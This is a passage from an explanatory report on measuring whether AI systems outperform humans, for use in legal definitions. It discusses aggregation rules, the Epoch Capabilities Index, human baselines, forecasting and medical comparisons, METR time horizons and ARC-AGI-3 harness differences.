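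Instead of using a fixed dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a system must be able to do, give examples, and let anyone grade it by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the test questions. The method suits regulators less well, because two graders could reach different totals for the same system, and a company just above a legal threshold would dispute the grading.

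Equal weights of 10% lead to some odd results for narrower skills. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as "pointer fluency", for which one test is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. No set of weights is obviously correct. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likewise argues that nothing determines how much maths should count against verbal skill in a measure of general ability.

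Each ability also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 for mathematics, so a later model gains nothing by being better at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. None of that would add a point. GPT-5's 57% is out of date now that other models have overtaken it, but the ceiling applies to any model scored this way. This is a serious gap for a law about massively capable systems, because the score measures how close a system is to one capable person but not how far it exceeds that person.

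Hendrycks and colleagues list further limits. The examples are in English and reflect particular cultures, the knowledge tests are selective, and a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything tested, not just anyone with a degree. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and still be severely limited by its amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

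In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents by four properties (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and give each agent a profile instead of a single score. A profile would distinguish AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, from a general assistant, which is useful when the two need different rules. But the drafters of a law would still need to decide which profiles it covers.

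### Averages and weakest links

An aggregation rule turns scores on many tasks into one verdict. The total in *A Definition of AGI* works as an average, so ten extra points for hearing make up for ten missing points for memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, and that an average lets a system look general while failing completely at something essential. He replaces the average with a family of rules:

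$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

- $n$ is the number of abilities.
- $s_i$ is the system's score on ability $i$.
- $p$ sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Lower values make weaknesses count for more.

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. At $-1$ it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, and as $p$ approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati avoids choosing one value by averaging the results for all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The 58% is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5.

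These lower figures depend on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's should be zero because it scored zero on memory. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. One billionth would have given about 8%, and one hundredth about 39%. Nobody can say whether a system with no measurable memory has a millionth or a hundredth of a person's, so the exact figure means very little.

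He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a demanding set of puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed GPT-5's scores without changing the 24%.

Fourati's more interesting argument draws on human psychology. People who do well on one mental ability tend to do well on the others, and a severe weakness in working memory also limits reasoning. Fourati infers that an AI system's weakest ability should hold back the rest. That is plausible for long projects, where a system without memory keeps losing track of its work. But unlike a human brain, an AI system can get some missing abilities from outside software, as the long context window partly shows. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine limited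 by its weakest parts, so they disagree with Fourati less than a reader might conclude from the two scores.

In a simpler example, System A scores 95 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while System B scores 80 on all ten.

| Aggregation rule | System A | System B | Ahead | Can strengths offset weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 85.5 | 80 | A | Yes, point for point |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 80 | B | Partly, but nothing makes up for a zero |
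| Minimum | 0 | 80 | B | No |
| Abilities at 80 or more | 9 | 10 | B | No, and points above 80 earn nothing |
| Maximum | 95 | 80 | A | Completely, since one strength is enough |

Small changes can reverse several of these results. If the count required 90 instead of 80, A would have nine abilities and B none. If the tenth ability had a weight of 16% instead of 10%, B would lead even on the average. B would also lead if the tenth ability were split in two and all eleven had equal weight, because A's average would fall to 77.7. *A Definition of AGI* makes this kind of split when it counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities. On Fourati's scale, the lead switches when $p$ is about 0.61, so A wins only under rules fairly close to the ordinary average.

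Taking the minimum also lets a single badly chosen ability ruin the result. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a hypothetical bat scientist who admires human vision but finds human echolocation atrocious. If the bat counted echolocation as an essential ability and used the minimum to score general intelligence, every human would score close to zero.

The best rule depends on what it is for. The minimum, or a count with a high pass mark, suits the question of whether a system could take over a whole job, because doing one task badly can rule a system out. Both are poor rules for a law about danger. System A could be extremely good at breaking into computers, and therefore dangerous, even if it was hopeless at music. A developer could also stay outside the law by leaving one ability undeveloped, or by switching off the system's memory during the test.

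Averaging the scores can also miss dangerous systems. A system that scores 100 on three abilities and 0 on the other seven averages only 30, but those three might be all that an attack requires. Using the maximum score would include this system, but it would also include far too many others, such as a program that can only play Go.

A better rule for danger would list particular harms and, for each one, the abilities someone needs to cause it. The law would cover any system that reached a set level in all the abilities listed for at least one harm. Strengths could then never cancel a weakness that would stop the attack, and irrelevant weaknesses would not count. The drawback, which Maas identified for critical capabilities, is that somebody has to list the harms in advance. A drafter worried about omissions could add a second test of general breadth, for which the average or a count would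 be more suitable than the minimum.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

All these rules assume that every system has taken the same tests. In practice they have not. Older models never attempted the newest benchmarks, and newer models would get nearly everything right on the old ones. Epoch AI, a research group, deals with this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

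$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

- $\text{score}(m,b)$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, between 0 and 1.
- $C_m$ is the model's capability.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty.
- $\alpha_b$ (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. With a steep slope, a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score.
- $\sigma$ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

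A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model two units above it about 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test through other models that share tests with each of them, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

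The capability scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Stretching the scale doesn't change them either, if the slopes are adjusted to match. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one easy benchmark, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index uses different units, chosen so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

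Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that people argued about in January, has 152. According to Epoch AI's results page, *Claude Opus 4.5*, it ranked second among 148 models on release and later fell to 61st of 240. The page lists the index's best score as 173. The one-point difference is unsurprising, because Epoch AI recalculates all scores when new results arrive, and a model's score can change even if its own data have not.

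The ranking seems fairly trustworthy. *Messier* (2026) applied a simpler formula to a different collection of benchmark results, and its ranking of 74 models broadly agrees with Epoch's. The comparison used ranks rather than values, so it doesn't test the size of the gaps between models.

The gaps between scores are harder to defend. Epoch AI intends equal gaps to be equally impressive, so Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 suggests a bigger advance than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the gaps come from the S-shaped curve, which Epoch assumes has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Other curves might fit about as well and would space the models differently. The gaps also depend on the mix of benchmarks. If testers add many hard coding benchmarks, models that are good at coding move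 up, partly because the index then measures more of what they do well. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024. The essay suggests that new benchmarks may help explain this, since many reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time as models designed for reasoning, but it says the evidence is far from conclusive.

A single number also hides uneven performance across tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 in an earlier version of the ranking. It scored 170 on maths, a record at the time, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model. They cite an analysis in which a second number, nicknamed "Claudiness", captured Claude models' tendency to be strong at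 coding and weak at vision and maths.

A law about danger that relied on the index could miss some dangerous models, because the index is an average. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. Its separate cybersecurity index would be more relevant to a law about cyberattacks. A fixed legal threshold would be awkward with either index, since a model could cross it because of someone else's test results.

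These values don't show whether a model outperforms people, because the formula accounts for models and benchmarks but not for human performance. Epoch AI therefore calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models with each other.

Epoch could in principle give the same benchmarks to people and place them on the scale as if they were another model, but people might fit it badly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a single scale works within each group, language models or people, because the members of the group resemble each other. A person who can follow a film but knows little organic chemistry has a profile unlike any model's, so their position on the scale would depend heavily on which benchmarks they took.

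Some researchers tie model scores to a human quantity instead, such as how long a task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch can merge many benchmarks because it does not require such a link, but that its index is harder to interpret as a result. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research and development, keeps the link by covering a narrower subject. It adapts Epoch's method but starts from whether, and by how much, each AI agent's program beats a human reference solution. This clearly connects the results to human work, though only to the particular programs used as references. The human solution is not placed on the resulting scale because a program cannot outperform itself.

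A model can rank high on an index without outperforming people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch set for an employee.

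## Which humans are the standard, and by how much

Epoch AI judged the six models against the standard it sets for its own employees. A model that falls short may still write, calculate and program better than most adults. "Outperforms humans" therefore means little without a reference group (the humans testers compare the AI with) and a margin (how far ahead of them it must be).

### From the average adult to all of humanity

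The average adult is the lowest standard in common use. An AI needs almost no skill to meet it in specialist work, since most adults cannot read an X-ray or fly a helicopter. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that invites a customer to try its newly announced human-level AI. When the AI cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, the company replies that most people can't either.

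Hendrycks and colleagues use the well-educated adult as their standard and test for abilities that such people frequently have. They explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults, which they regard as superhuman. They therefore say their definition describes "human-level AI" and not "economy-level AI".

The skilled worker is usually a harder standard, because people who cannot do the job don't count. Morris and colleagues would compare an AI's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the comparison group changes with the task. Many people write English fluently, and most of them are ordinary, but the few who can do research in quantum physics are highly selected. An AI that reaches the median of each group gets the same "Competent" rating for both tasks, although matching the median physics researcher is a far greater achievement.

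METR's definition of AGI sets the standard above the skilled worker, at the expert, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets it at the best individual. A team can do better than its best member by dividing the work and catching mistakes, but none of the well-known definitions uses a team of a stated size. Aguirre's definition of superintelligence sets the standard higher still, at humanity's collective expertise.

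Some definitions don't specify which humans are the standard. OpenAI's charter mentions only "humans". Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, point out that this doesn't specify which people. They think Legg's definition best fits their Competent level, and OpenAI's best fits their Exceptional level, which starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. That is a demanding reading of OpenAI's charter, because a system that beats the median worker also outperforms humans in an ordinary sense of the words.

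### One score, several verdicts

Suppose an AI scores 75 on a test with no maximum score. Adults average 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 15. Skilled workers average 70, with a standard deviation of 10. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the AI is 1.67 standard deviations above the average adult and beats about 95% of adults. It is only half a standard deviation above the average skilled worker, so it beats about 69% of skilled workers. The best of 1,000 skilled workers would score about 102.

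| Reference group | A definition that uses it | Score needed to match it | Is 75 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Aguirre's human-competitive AI | 50 | Yes |
| Median skilled worker | DeepMind's Competent level | 70 | Yes |
| 90th percentile of skilled workers | DeepMind's Expert level | 83 | No |
| 99th percentile of skilled workers | DeepMind's Exceptional level | 93 | No |
| Best of 1,000 skilled workers | DeepMind's Superhuman level, if these are the best humans | 102, and the AI must exceed it | No |
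| Humanity as a whole | Aguirre's superintelligence | At least 102 | No |

The AI is Competent at this test on DeepMind's scale. It would be a Competent AGI only if it did as well on most other cognitive tasks.

The best human's score depends on how many people do the work. With the same average and spread, the best of ten skilled workers would score about 85 and the best of a million about 119. An AI could therefore lose its lead over the best human because an occupation had grown, even if the typical worker had not improved. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, which is often a poor guide to the very highest scores.

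The required margin matters as much as the comparison group. If skilled workers score 70 on average, an AI needs 70 to "match" them and any higher score, even 70.1, to "exceed" them. "Significantly outperform" is harder to interpret because "significantly" can mean either that the difference is statistically significant or that it is large.

In statistics, a lead is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Whether a lead is significant depends heavily on how many people take the test. If testers recruited nine skilled workers who averaged 70, the AI's five-point lead would not be significant at the usual 5% level. With 25 workers it would be, and with 1,000 even a one-point lead would be significant. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would therefore have a reason to test as few people as possible.

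If "significantly" means "by a lot", the definition needs a numerical threshold, such as a lead of one or two standard deviations of the human comparison group's scores.

| Wording | Average adult | Average skilled worker | Best of 1,000 skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 50 | 70 | 102 |
| Exceed | Above 50 | Above 70 | Above 102 |
| Outperform by one standard deviation | 65 | 80 | 112 |
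| Outperform by two standard deviations | 80 | 90 | 122 |

With a score of 75, the AI significantly outperforms the average adult if the required lead is one standard deviation, but not if it is two. It doesn't significantly outperform the average skilled worker under either rule. For superintelligence, AI Futures requires a margin of twice the gap between the median professional and the best human, which would put the threshold at about 166.

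### How testers measure people

In the invented example, skilled workers' scores are already known. Real testers have to measure them by creating a human baseline, the performance of a reference group on the same test. They recruit people, give them the same tasks as the AI, grade the answers by the same rules and summarise the results. Mistakes at any of these steps can change whether the AI counts as outperforming humans.

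The most common worry is that testers recruit too few people. If they tested only five skilled workers from the example, the group's average would exceed 75 about one time in eight, making the AI appear to lose to the typical worker. Small groups also understate how well the best human can do. The best of five skilled workers would score about 82, so an AI that scored 90 would probably beat everyone in the study but still score well below the best of 1,000.

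The participants may also be the wrong people, or may not try. An unpaid volunteer has little reason to spend an hour on a difficult question. If lack of effort cut the workers' average from 70 to 60, the AI would seem to beat 93% of them instead of 69%. Testers can also understate human performance by taking away tools that people normally use at work.

The way results are summarized can also introduce error. Comparing a model's best result from ten attempts with the average person's only attempt would favor the model. And if the human baseline has no margin of error, readers can't tell whether a lead is real or due to luck.

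*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, covers most of these problems. Under this standard, developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. They should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and AI tests, and justify any difference in how they summarise human and model performance.

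When a human baseline is not feasible, perhaps because very few people have the relevant expertise, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks the developer to explain why and to offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. This is sensible for a safety report, but a law whose definition requires AI to outperform humans would still need a way to establish what humans can do.

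*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' model reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. Three reports are a small sample, and developers may have improved their reporting since. Still, a regulator reading such reports might not have been able to tell which humans a model had outperformed.

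### Microsoft's diagnostic system and general physicians

Medicine is a good test of how much it matters which humans AI is compared with, because doctors specialise and can normally consult reference books. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a new way to test it. Microsoft turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises in which the doctor or AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and provides information on request.

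MAI-DxO is a system built on ordinary models. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* describes it as coordinating a simulated panel of clinical experts, which updates its theories as results come in. In the 2025 tests, it raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. Any claim that the AI outperforms doctors is therefore about the whole system, not just the model inside it.

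The 2025 study reported that the AI was right 85.5% of the time, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. They also pointed out that the study restricted the physicians' access to textbooks and colleagues, which doctors ordinarily rely on.

The version that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 answers part of this criticism. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main results:

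| Cases | General physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases, no reference materials for the physicians | 22% | 83% |
| The same cases, with textbooks and internet searches | 36% | 83% |
| Cases based on US emergency admissions | 47% | 80% |

Reference materials raised the physicians' score by nearly two thirds, so testing them without textbooks had made them look worse. But the AI was still more than twice as accurate, which means the lack of textbooks cannot explain most of the gap.

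The choice of physicians might explain more of it. The same news report cites the technology site TechCrunch, which noted that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle cases this difficult. A generalist should often refer such a patient, but a score for correct diagnoses gives no credit for referrals.

Specialists would be a harder standard, but a cardiologist might do no better than a generalist on a rare skin disease. The AI could therefore have a higher overall score on the 304 cases than any individual specialist and still lose to the relevant specialist on most of them. It cannot beat the medical profession as a whole, because the answer key consists of diagnoses that doctors eventually reached, though perhaps with more time and tests than the physicians in the study had. The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO outperforms general physicians on these exercises, but they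 don't show whether it outperforms the people who would treat the patients.

### Professional forecasters and bots

No fixed score counts as good forecasting, because scores depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record would be unimpressive if the questions asked whether the sun would rise tomorrow. Testers can therefore only compare forecasters with each other, and the comparison is useful only if it includes groups whose ability is already familiar.

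Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares bots with ten of its professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Both groups predict the same real events, and a head-to-head score gives the average difference per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the team of Pros led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros' lead was 20.03 points.

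The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. The result is therefore not good evidence that the Pros were better.

There is no proof that the bots matched the Pros either. A p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 points implies a standard error of roughly three points, so either team could truly be ahead by about six. Even a Pro lead of 8.9 points in late 2024 was not statistically significant. To show that the bots match the Pros, testers would need to decide in advance how small a gap counts as a tie, then ask enough questions to rule out a larger one. Narrowing the uncertainty to two points either way would take roughly ten times as many questions.

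Comparing individuals also changes the conclusion. Four of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, so no bot outperformed the best human in the group. The conclusion also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 trailed the Pros by 12.08 points.

One bot's result shows the effect of the reference group even more clearly. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that this put it in the top 3% compared with all 1,130 human entrants. But only 54 people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and among them 33rd place was below the middle. Many of the other entrants had probably made too few forecasts to rank high, so finishing ahead of them depended as much on answering many questions as on skill.

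The result depends on which humans the models are compared with. On ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median member of the public ranked 22nd by October 2025, but superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still ahead of the models. Their Brier score (the mean squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better) was 0.081, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the gap had probably closed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that "parity" here means the models and superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable, which, as with the Metaculus result, is weaker than showing that they are equal. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also reports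 that in August 2026 a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and bots held five of the top ten places.

A law about AI that "outperforms humans at forecasting" would therefore have covered leading models by October 2025 if "humans" meant the median member of the public. If it meant the best professionals, the law would not have covered those models in the summer of 2026, based on the Metaculus results.

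### Any human, or all humans together

The problem in the medical example extends beyond medicine, because people divide up knowledge among themselves, while one AI system can hold a great deal of it at once.

Yampolskiy uses this to argue that no human is a general intelligence. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People fail this test when compared with each other, since few could do leading research in quantum physics, and when compared with machines. By 2020, AI programs could recover passwords from the sound of typing and predict a person's age from a retinal image, which he doubts any unaided human could learn to do. People also cannot easily transfer their skills to one another, whereas an AI could in theory combine the skills of many programs. He argues that a single system with the abilities of 2020's programs would on average have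 outperformed any person across all possible fields, though perhaps not humanity acting together.

Much of this argument depends on the phrase "all possible fields". Most possible problems interest nobody, and a machine could raise its average across all of them through thousands of skills with no practical use. Yampolskiy also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, but this follows from his unusually strict definition of "general". Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system could be an AGI without being able to do anything that people cannot.

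His narrower point about combined skills is much stronger, and it holds for ordinary work too. Suppose there are 100 fields, each with its own specialists, and an AI scores 75 in all of them. The best specialist in each field scores 102 there and 50, the same as an average adult, in the other 99, which averages to about 50.5. The AI's average is then far higher than any person's, even though the best specialist in each field outscores it there.

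This AI "outperforms every human" if the standard is each person's average across all fields, but not if the standard is the best person in each field, which would require a score above 102 in all 100 fields. Even a system that achieved this might not outperform humanity as a whole, because people working together can do things that none of them could do alone, such as designing and building an airliner.

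When a definition sets a separate human standard for each task, a system has to do more than any one person can to meet it. Even a Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale has to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming, and so on across most cognitive tasks, which is a wider range of skills than any human has ever had.

The ten-ability test that Hendrycks and colleagues use has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose 90% of well-educated adults could get full marks on any given ability. If the abilities were unrelated, only about 35% would get full marks on all ten. Mental abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but still below 90%.

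A comparison with humanity as a whole must also specify how many copies of the AI may take part. Comparing one copy with eight billion people would be lopsided, since a company can run many copies at once. If the company may use as many as it can afford, the outcome depends on its supply of chips as well as the model's ability.

Humanity can't take a test as a group, so any measure of its combined ability has to be indirect. Famous unsolved problems come closest to a direct test, because an AI that solves one has done something humanity had not managed. De Neufville notes that AI systems can now solve important open problems in mathematics. But a problem may have stayed open partly because few people worked on it, and success in mathematics doesn't show that a system could outperform humanity at medicine or running a company.

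Humanity's combined ability is probably too high a standard for a law about danger because, as Yampolskiy points out, superiority in a few strategic fields could be enough to make a system dangerous.

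## Time, cost, tools and real work

Even when a definition specifies the tasks, the humans used for comparison and the margin by which a system must outperform them, the same system can meet it under some test conditions and fail it under others. These conditions include how many attempts, how much time and money, and which tools each side gets. Most definitions of advanced AI don't specify them, although they can change a clear loss into a clear win.

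### More attempts and more steps

Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of solving a programming problem at each attempt, and a human programmer has a 60% chance. With one attempt each, the human does far better. Now suppose the testers give the AI five attempts and use a checker that always recognises a correct program. The AI fails only if all five attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, the AI's chance of success is

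$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

It overtakes the human at the third attempt, when its chance reaches 66%. But small changes to these conditions can reverse the result again.

| Conditions | AI | Human | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 30% | 60% | Human |
| Five attempts for the AI, one for the human, perfect checker | 83% | 60% | AI |
| Five attempts each, perfect checker | 83% | 99% | Human |
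| Five attempts for the AI, but the checker passes one wrong program in five | 64% | 60% | AI, narrowly |
| Five attempts for the AI, perfect checker, but six problems in ten are beyond it | 40% | 60% | Human |

With the faulty checker, the AI submits the first program that passes, and that program is wrong 30% of the time. In the last row, the AI's average success rate is still 30% per attempt, but it has a 75% chance on four problems in ten and no chance on the others, so repeated attempts help only with the problems it can sometimes solve.

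The cost of checking also affects whether the AI or the human is cheaper. Suppose an AI attempt costs $20, a human attempt costs $200, and each keeps trying until it succeeds. If checking is free, a correct program costs about $67 on average with the AI and $333 with the human. If an expert charges $200 to check each attempt, those costs rise to $733 and $667, because the AI fails more often and so needs more checks. The human becomes cheaper once a check costs more than $160.

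Time limits can also matter. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would probably widen the gap, because Sol would run out of time on many tasks.

Long tasks have the opposite effect to extra attempts. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of completing twenty steps is

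$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish 36% of 20-step tasks, while a person who gets each step right 98% of the time would finish 67%. A test made up of short questions could make the two look almost equal, because they differ by only three percentage points on a single step. If the AI noticed and fixed half of its errors, its chance of finishing would rise to 60%.

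### METR's time horizon

METR's "time horizon" measures how long a task can be before an AI model becomes unreliable, where a task's length is the time people take to do it. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. The model itself may need ten minutes or a whole day for the same task.

METR first paid people to do the tasks, which were mostly in software. They earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached eight hours without finishing, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. METR recorded a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If three people finished in two, four and eight hours, the length would be four hours, and a fourth person who gave up would not affect it. Leaving out failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than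 they are for a typical worker.

The models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit and a generous limit on how much text they could process. For each model, METR fits a curve of this form to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

- $t$ is the time the task takes people.
- $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.
- $\beta$ (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
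- $\sigma$ (sigma) is the S-shaped curve that also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithms, doubling $t$ from one hour to two changes the bracket by the same amount as doubling it from ten to twenty, and either change lowers the predicted chance of success.

The same curve gives a horizon for any required level of reliability. An imaginary model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would have these:

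| Required chance of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

Someone who can easily check the work and try again might reasonably use the ten-hour figure. A hospital that had to accept the first answer might care more about the three-minute figure. However, the curve is least reliable at such extremes, because testers would need a huge number of attempts to confirm a 99% success rate.

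According to the emptysqua.re review, the 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from spring 2026.

Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needs much longer ones. An estimate of 12 hours therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the shape of the curve. According to Metavert, METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and corrected the figure the following month. Metavert adds that 16 hours is at the upper end of what the tasks can measure.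 A result of "at least 16 hours" may therefore reflect the test's limit more than the model's ability.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions research notes that METR has published on how its modelling assumptions affect its results. METR has also enlarged its set of tasks, so older and newer figures are not strictly comparable. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay measurements of new models or lead METR to skip some. If a law set its threshold using METR's time horizons, a regulator might therefore have no figure for the model it most wanted to regulate.

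Some work also has no clear moment of success. For example, a program can nearly always be made a little faster. METR (2026) has proposed a separate measure, the "expenditure horizon", for such optimisation problems.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in the series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet began as a test of how efficiently a system learns. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

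The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Later levels carry more weight, and the penalty for using more actions than the human baseline is quadratic (*Schema*, 2026), so a system that needs twice as many actions to complete a level earns about a quarter of the credit. A score of 100% means that the system completed every level of every game in about as many actions as the baseline, or fewer.

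In March 2026 the best models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to score 100%, but only in a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, scoring 97.5% on an adapted setup and 49.8% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%. A law with a threshold of 75% on the standard setup would therefore cover Fable 5.2 but not Astra.

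The two setups use different harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its inputs and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, describes both. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

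| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapted harness scored higher and cost less at every effort level. More reasoning made a large difference on the standard harness but very little on the adapted one.

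OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the harness kept the reasoning and compressed old context. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair.

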